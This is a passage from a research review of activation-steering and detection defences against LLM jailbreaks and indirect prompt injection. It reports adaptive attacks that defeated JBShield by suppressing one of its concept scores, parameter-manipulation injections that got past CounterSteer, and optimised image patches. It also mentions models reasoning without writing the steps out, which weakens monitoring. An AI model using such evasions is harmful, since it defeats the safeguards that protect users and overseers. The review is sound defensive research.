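That could mean SafeInt is hard to get around, or that the attacks didn't make good use of the access. Wu and colleagues say they followed the settings in the original attack papers, but they don't give the number of search steps or describe any change to the attacks' objectives. A search that is optimised only for a compliant answer can get past the edit at layer 12 only by trial and error. The test doesn't cover an attacker who knows how the edit works and might target it directly. SafeInt was also trained on GCG jailbreaks, so testing it against GCG relatively favours the defence.

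Fifty prompts per test set are enough to rule out a collapse of the defence. Without it, Vicuna answered 90% of the GCG prompts on AdvBench, so answering none of 50 under live attack is a large improvement. But the sample is too small to measure the remaining risk. Three successful attacks out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. Wu and colleagues also tested only one model this way.

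### How an informed attacker defeated JBShield

JBShield's history shows how much can depend on the attacker's skill. The defence looks for two directions in activation space. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from the plain harmful requests behind them. Its detector measures how closely a prompt's activation matches each direction, and flags the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. An editing stage strengthens the first concept and weakens the second:

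h ← h + δₜvₜ and h ← h − δⱼvⱼ

Here vₜ and vⱼ are the two directions, and δₜ and δⱼ set the strength of each edit.

For five of their nine attacks, JBShield's developers treated the defended model as a new target and generated 50 fresh prompts, a more careful test than replaying old ones. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. They also ran three attacks designed to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept. None of these succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The highest success rate among the three was 18%, for an AutoDAN-based attack on Vicuna-7B.

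Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test on Llama-3-8B. Their attacker knew the model's weights and everything about the defence, including its directions and thresholds, but could only add text to the prompt. The attacker had up to 600 search steps for each of 100 harmful requests.

The attacker got a harmful answer past the detector on 47 requests and past the editing stage on 27. Derya and Sunar report these as 53.4% and 30.7% because they count only the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt didn't stop the attack. By the same count, the attack succeeded 44% to 64% of the time against the recalibrated detectors and 26% to 38% of the time against the editing stage.

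The main weakness was the rule that a prompt must show both concepts. In the main test, every candidate prompt still showed the jailbreak concept clearly, but none showed enough of the toxic concept to trigger an alarm. The editing stage did better because, as Derya and Sunar describe it, each half acts independently, so the model still received the push away from the jailbreak concept. (JBShield's own paper describes the editing stage as active only after the detector has flagged a prompt.)

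Both teams gave the attacker knowledge of JBShield and tested the same model, but JBShield's developers measured a 0% attack success rate and Derya and Sunar measured 53%. JBShield's developers don't describe their attack's objective in detail, so it's hard to say exactly why it failed. Derya and Sunar's early attempts, which targeted the model's refusal and ignored the detector, succeeded only 1% to 6% of the time. If they had stopped there, they would have appeared to confirm the original result. A low success rate in an adaptive test therefore shows only that the particular attack failed, and the same caution applies to SafeInt's result.

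### The replacement for JBShield

Derya and Sunar then built a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations of the last five tokens match the refusal direction at three layers, which gives a profile f of 15 numbers. It compares this profile with those of 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

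The vector μ is a group's average profile, and the matrix Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within that group. An unusual combination of values counts as far from the group even if each value is ordinary by itself. RTV flags a prompt if its profile is far from both groups. It lets plain harmful requests through on the assumption that the model will refuse them.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, but this is less impressive because Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how that attack changed the activations. They therefore also attacked RTV itself, again with full knowledge of its settings. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

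More steps might not help the attacker much. The few successful searches took 181 steps on average, while most of the failed ones ran close to the 600-step limit. But the defence's own designers ran these attacks, as JBShield's did in 2025, and they tested the defence on only one model.

RTV is also weaker than JBShield against some ordinary attacks. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with JBShield's 77%, and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 97%. JBShield had the advantage of calibrating on examples of each attack, while RTV uses none. PAIR writes natural-sounding text whose activations look much like those of harmless prompts, so making a detector harder to evade with an optimised suffix doesn't necessarily help against it. RTV also flagged 7% of harmless instructions from Alpaca, few of which sound dangerous. It only detects attacks, so an operator still has to decide what to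 do with a flagged prompt.

### Does a narrow defence give the attacker an easy target?

If a defence depends on a few heads or a single direction, an attacker who knows this only has to change the few numbers that the defence reads or edits. JBShield's detector, for example, reduces a prompt to two scores, and hiding one of them was enough to evade it. The attacker's search took about 40 steps on average.

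The usual reply is that an attacker who can only send prompts has no direct control over the activations. Changing one word moves thousands of them, and a change that hides an attack from the defence may also stop the attack from working. Derya and Sunar found some evidence of this. When they lowered one of JBShield's scores, the other tended to rise. Against RTV, their attacks overcame the model's refusal about 95% of the time but rarely kept the profile normal as well. They argue that the two goals conflict because suppressing a refusal moves the activations away from the pattern harmless prompts produce.

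Attackers do much better when they can directly edit the vectors that represent the input tokens, instead of choosing words. Derya and Sunar cite earlier studies in which such attacks bypassed outlier detectors similar to RTV and broke Circuit Breakers every time. Users of a hosted service can't edit those vectors, which supports the reply. But the attack on JBShield used only text, so choosing words can be enough when the defence checks very little.

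In the other results, defences with smaller targets don't consistently hold up worse. DDPO adds one learned vector at one layer, yet it removed about half of the successful adaptive attacks. AttentionSwitch, which rescales a fifth of all heads, removed 64%. SafeInt edits one token at one layer, which is about as small as a target can be, and has the lowest adaptive attack success rates of the three. A small target probably matters only if the attacker aims at it. Derya and Sunar aimed at JBShield's concepts, whereas the published descriptions of the AttentionSwitch and SafeInt tests mention only standard searches run on the defended model.

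This makes it hard to predict how the steering methods would fare. AlphaSteer's push at each layer depends on a single weighted sum of the activation, which gives an informed attacker an obvious target. But AlphaSteer edits several layers, so an attacker would have to control that sum at each of them while still getting a useful answer.

### Defences whose main tests don't settle the matter

The main tests of Attention Sharpening, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and Jailbreak Antidote used standard attacks rather than adaptive ones, and CAST's main tests used no jailbreaks. A high score against standard attacks is evidence that a defence stops those attacks, but it doesn't show that the defence would stop an attack designed to beat it.

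Li and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated DETAM mainly on "a limited set of adversarial prompts". Kaneko and colleagues independently tested it against attacks that kept revising their prompts, which is closer to an adaptive test. DETAM did much worse there than in Li and colleagues' main test, although adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

Developers of related defences have started to run adaptive tests too. *SafeSteer* (2025) includes one for models that take images, and *CounterSteer* (2026) reports several for agents. In the *CounterSteer* tests, the defence stopped attackers from hijacking the agent's tools but left one weakness.

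## Do the defences work on reasoning models, agents and images?

Nearly all the results so far come from short chats with models that answer immediately. Newer systems often write out long reasoning before they answer, read web pages and emails on a user's behalf, or take images as input. An edit that works in a short chat may act at the wrong moment or on the wrong text there.

### Written reasoning can resist an edit or carry it forward

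Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model that writes its reasoning before its answer. They steered it away from refusal, so their results apply to defences only indirectly. For 100 harmful requests that the model refused, they subtracted a refusal direction at one layer for every token. They took one version of the direction from the marker that ends the user's instruction and another from the marker that ends the reasoning.

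| Reasoning available to the model | Direction subtracted | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from its refusal | None | 0% |
| Original | End of instruction | 39% |
| Original | End of reasoning | 43% |
| None | End of instruction | 70% |
| New, written under steering | End of instruction | 94% |
| The same new reasoning | None | 48% |

The source of the direction made little difference, since 39% and 43% are only four prompts apart. Yang and colleagues could compare the two sources only with the original reasoning in place, because the marker that ends the reasoning doesn't appear until the model has finished reasoning.

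The reasoning mattered far more. Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the model kept its original reasoning, which supported refusing. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it answered almost everything. About half of that effect remained with the new reasoning in place and the steering switched off.

The reasoning model that Yang and colleagues tested was about as easy to steer as an ordinary chat model when steering was active while it reasoned. They conclude that reasoning makes models more resistant to steering, but the resistance appears when the reasoning is fixed in advance, which isn't how people normally use these models.

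If steering towards refusal works the same way, the timing of a defence matters. AdaSteer edits every token, so it would influence the reasoning as well as the answer. DETAM boosts attention for only the first five tokens, which in a reasoning model would be the start of the reasoning, long before the model refuses or complies. Applying an edit only after the reasoning ends might not help either, because it would have to counteract reasoning that may already favour complying.

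SafeInt and Jailbreak Antidote edit the last token of the prompt, so their effect would have to last through all of the reasoning. The 48% result suggests that some of the effect could, but Yang and colleagues steered throughout the reasoning and didn't test such a brief edit.

Scoring a reasoning model's answers is also harder. In a sample of 50 hand-labelled answers, a search for stock phrases found only 36% of this model's refusals, so this method could make a working defence look ineffective.

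### Fixing the refusal before the reasoning starts

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found that a change made before a model starts reasoning can still have an effect after the reasoning ends. Their method, ACT, trains small matrices added to the model's weights, so it isn't an inference-time edit, but its target is a set of activations.

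ACT uses pairs of prompts: a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. Both end with the same few formatting tokens, typically about six, which close the user's turn and open the model's. Training minimises

Σ ‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain)‖²

over those tokens and all layers. Here h₀ is the original model's activation on the plain request, and h is the activation of the model in training on the jailbreak. The model thus learns to start its reasoning from the same internal state whether or not someone has disguised the request.

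Shah and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, which trains the model to reproduce its original reasoning and answer to the plain request. Each method used about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 harmless prompts per model. For each defended model, they then used reinforcement learning to train a new 7-billion-parameter language model to find prompts that worked. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of 40 attempts succeeded.

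| | Attack success, undefended | With BCT | With ACT | MMLU, undefended → ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3 → 75.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9 → 70.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9 → 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6 → 66.9 |

ACT did very well on three of the five models, but Gemma still complied with a third of the requests, so the method isn't reliable across models. ACT also lowered MMLU scores by a substantial 3 to 8 points. The attacker saw only the models' replies, and Shah and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to gradients might do better.

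Another test gave the trained models reasoning that the undefended model had written while complying with a jailbreak. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, but BCT lost its protection on most models. One test on Qwen3-8B left the compliant reasoning unfinished. The ACT model continued it for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and refused 95% of the time.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that compliant reasoning alone produced 48% compliance. The results probably differ because ACT trains a much stronger refusal state into the model than it had originally, at the point where the reasoning begins.

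Ordinary steering can also reproduce part of ACT's effect. Shah and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the ACT model's, averaged the differences, and added the resulting direction to the activations of Qwen3-8B without ACT training. At a strength of 10, the model refused nearly all jailbreaks. False refusals stayed near zero up to a strength of 5 but reached about 21% at the strongest setting. The direction worked well on the two Qwen models but only partly on the other three.

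Shah and colleagues suggest that this could lead to defences that need no training. Their own direction, however, requires training the ACT model before subtracting its activations. The direction might still be useful to an operator who wants to adjust its strength afterwards.

### The same steering works differently after different training

An edit that works on one model may fail on another partly because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, taught the models to copy good answers. A second version of it added written reasoning before each safety decision. The third method, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

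In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations at around layers 22 to 30 after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO. After training with reasoning, its relative length grew gradually across the network with no sharp peak. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-based training. The comparison with ORPO isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO used 11,179 training prompts while the other two methods used 20,000, most of them harmless.

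The components responsible for refusal changed too. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning was a head in layer 30 that suppressed refusals. After reasoning-based training, most of the influence shifted to a feed-forward network in layer 31. A defence that rescales heads would therefore have less effect on refusal in the second model, although both started from the same weights. In Qwen, feed-forward networks dominated after all three kinds of training.

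Nguyen and colleagues then steered the models towards refusal either at the layers with the longest refusal directions or at those with the largest causal effect on refusal. They measured causal effect by copying activations from one run into another. Surprisingly, steering worked less well at the layers with the largest causal effect. On the reasoning-trained Gemma, steering there lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 5.8 points, compared with 18.8 points at the other layers. On Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were 10.8 and 28.2 points.

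The more effective layers had a drawback on Qwen, where steering them made MMLU accuracy collapse. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. Llama did worst of all, with accuracy on a 200-question sample falling as follows:

| Steering strength | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between Llama's representations of safety and knowledge, but the scores are weak evidence for that. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of zero means the model had stopped producing usable answers. Even the unsteered models scored barely better than guessing. Activation lengths also differ between models, so a strength of 5 may be a proportionally much larger change for Llama than for Gemma.

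Steering a single head worked poorly wherever it was tried. On Gemma, it barely reduced attack success after supervised fine-tuning, and on Llama, strong steering produced loops and repeated questions. This fits the results for AttentionSwitch, which worked much better with 20% of heads than with 1%. The single-head results don't show that edits to many heads would fail on these models.

An operator who fine-tunes a model further should therefore fit and test the defence again. Choosing layers by their measured causal effect isn't a safe substitute for this.

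### Steering agents away from hidden instructions

An agent that reads emails or web pages faces a different attack, called indirect prompt injection. The user is honest, but someone else has hidden an instruction in the text the agent retrieves. Pushing the agent towards refusal would be the wrong defence, because the agent should still finish the user's task.

*CounterSteer*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, instead weakens the tendency to treat retrieved text as instructions. Russinovich compared episodes in which a model followed a hidden instruction with matching episodes in which it didn't, and computed the average difference d. The defence subtracts this direction from every token of retrieved text as the model reads it, and then restores the activation's original length:

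h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here α sets the strength and σ is the typical spread of activations along d. If h is (3, 4) and the edit subtracts (3, 0), the result is (0, 4), which the last step stretches to (0, 5).

The edit needs no detector, because the software already records which tokens came from a tool. It is not applied to the user's words, so a prompt with no retrieved text gets the same answer as it would without the edit. This avoids the main cause of over-refusal in the steering defences for chat.

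Russinovich used a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer hidden instructions and, where the test allowed, adding it made the model follow more. One direction separated attacks from other text very well, but steering along it only lowered the attack success rate from 30.3% to 29.9%.

The main test used 180 attack episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools over several steps:

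| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

These are large reductions with modest drawbacks, and they extend to a model bigger than any in the chat tests. The 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b comes from grading that ignores unusual space and dash characters; the original grading gave 85.2%.

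Performance drops more when the agent has to reason about the retrieved text itself. When Russinovich placed test questions inside the edited text, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and its instruction-following score by 15.2, while its school maths score didn't change.

### The attack that survived

CounterSteer works well against hidden instructions for the agent to call a tool the user never asked for. It is much weaker against parameter manipulation, in which the agent performs the right action with a detail the attacker supplied, such as sending the email the user requested to the attacker's address.

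Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each attack on 18 samples with gpt-oss-20b. Unwanted tool calls succeeded on 3 samples, but parameter manipulation succeeded on 13, compared with all 18 without the defence. The defence cut the success rate of individual attempts from 70.8% to 30.3%, but repeated attempts offset much of that gain. When the attacker needed the agent to reproduce the hidden text exactly, only 1 sample failed.

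The likely reason is that the attack reached the decision through the model's written reasoning, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. The model typically quoted the hidden sentence in its reasoning before acting on it. Classifiers reading the activations of the hidden text could barely predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail (AUROC 0.527, where 0.5 is guessing), while those reading the activations where the model wrote the detail into its tool call reached 0.824 to 0.903.

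Extending the edit to the tokens the model writes made little difference. On 65 test samples, 4 attacks succeeded with the extra steering and 5 without it. SecAlign, which fine-tunes the weights, reduced the adaptive attack's success to 1 sample in 18, although its training had included similar wordings.

CounterSteer also can't help when the user tells the agent to follow whatever a document says. Russinovich treats this as outside the defence's scope, because obeying the document is then arguably what the user asked for.

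Informed attackers did better than the AgentDojo figures suggest, but not dramatically. An attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, down from 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence. On gpt-oss-20b, fixed starting texts accounted for 14.7 of the 17.5 percentage points, so rewriting added little. Another attacker, which had the exact steering vector and used gradients to search for suffixes, succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

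Russinovich still doesn't claim robustness against informed attackers in general. The tests involved no live human attackers and stopped after six rounds of rewriting, and Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air had no adaptive tests. The tests also left out text written to have only a small component along the steering direction. This omission matters because such text would be the closest equivalent of the attack that defeated JBShield.

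Defences against hidden instructions can fail when an attacker is trained against them, as Shah and colleagues found with ACT. On Qwen3-8B, ACT reduced the success rate of fixed injections to 3% or less across three benchmarks. When they trained an attacker against it, at least one of eight attempts succeeded in 59% of test cases. These tests were single exchanges rather than full agent tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with CounterSteer's.

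### Removing the shift that an image causes

Adding an image to a harmful request can make a vision-language model answer it, even when the text is unchanged. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence based on this observation, called JRS-Rem.

Unlike with a text jailbreak, the defender can get the plain request for comparison, simply by running the model again without the image. JRS-Rem subtracts the text-only activation from the full one to get the shift Δh that the image caused. It then measures how much of this shift lies along a jailbreak direction d, which runs from the average refused prompt to the average successful jailbreak:

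s = Δh·d

The defence subtracts sd from the last token's activation before the answer starts if s is more than 0.2 times the length of Δh. Suppose d is (1, 0). If Δh is (3, 4), its length is 5 and s is 3, so the ratio is 0.6 and the defence subtracts (3, 0), leaving a shift of (0, 4). If Δh is (0.5, 4), the ratio is about 0.12, so the defence changes nothing.

Wei and colleagues computed each model's direction from 100 examples. The table shows attack success when an openly harmful text accompanied a related picture with harmful keywords written on it:

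| Undefended → JRS-Rem | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

The defence works very well on the older models. Qwen3-VL resists most of these attacks without it, so there is much less to prevent. Scores on three tests of ordinary ability barely changed. One of the larger changes was a 1.5-point drop in Qwen3-VL's score on science questions. None of the three tests measures over-refusal.

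The choice of direction seems to matter. Removing a random component of the same size left LLaVA's attack success on HADES at 84.2%. ShiftDC, a competing defence that removes the part of the shift along a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts, lowered attack success only to 72.9%. This fits Wei and colleagues' view that the model still detects the harm but no longer refuses.

JRS-Rem is less reliable when the text is harmless and only the image contains the harmful request, because the text-only run then produces no refusal for comparison. On HADES, these attacks still succeeded 35.3% of the time on LLaVA, but only 3.6% on InternVL. The method doesn't address text-only jailbreaks.

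In the adaptive test, Wei and colleagues optimised a patch covering the top quarter of each image. The attacker knew the directions, the threshold and the removal rule, and tried to keep the shift just below the threshold. The best of these patches succeeded on 14 of 100 examples, compared with 12 for a patch optimised without knowledge of the defence.

The attack may have been weak, though. The ordinary patch succeeded 79% of the time on the undefended LLaVA, below the 84.9% for images with no patch. The same patch also had to work on all 100 requests. Tailoring the image and wording to each request would make the test much harder.

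### Reading activations in a deployed system

A developer can also read activations without editing them, as AISA's detector does, and use the result to flag an answer or start an investigation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes monitors of this kind that Anthropic runs in production. They build on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

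Part of the motivation is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This trend could limit how widely Yang and colleagues' results apply. If models make more of a decision outside the written reasoning, changing that reasoning may affect the answer less, and edits to the activations may matter more.

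Anthropic's monitors show that reading activations is practical in a deployed frontier system, but they aren't evidence that editing them would be. A monitor's false alarm can lead to a second check before it affects the user, whereas a mistaken edit changes the answer immediately.
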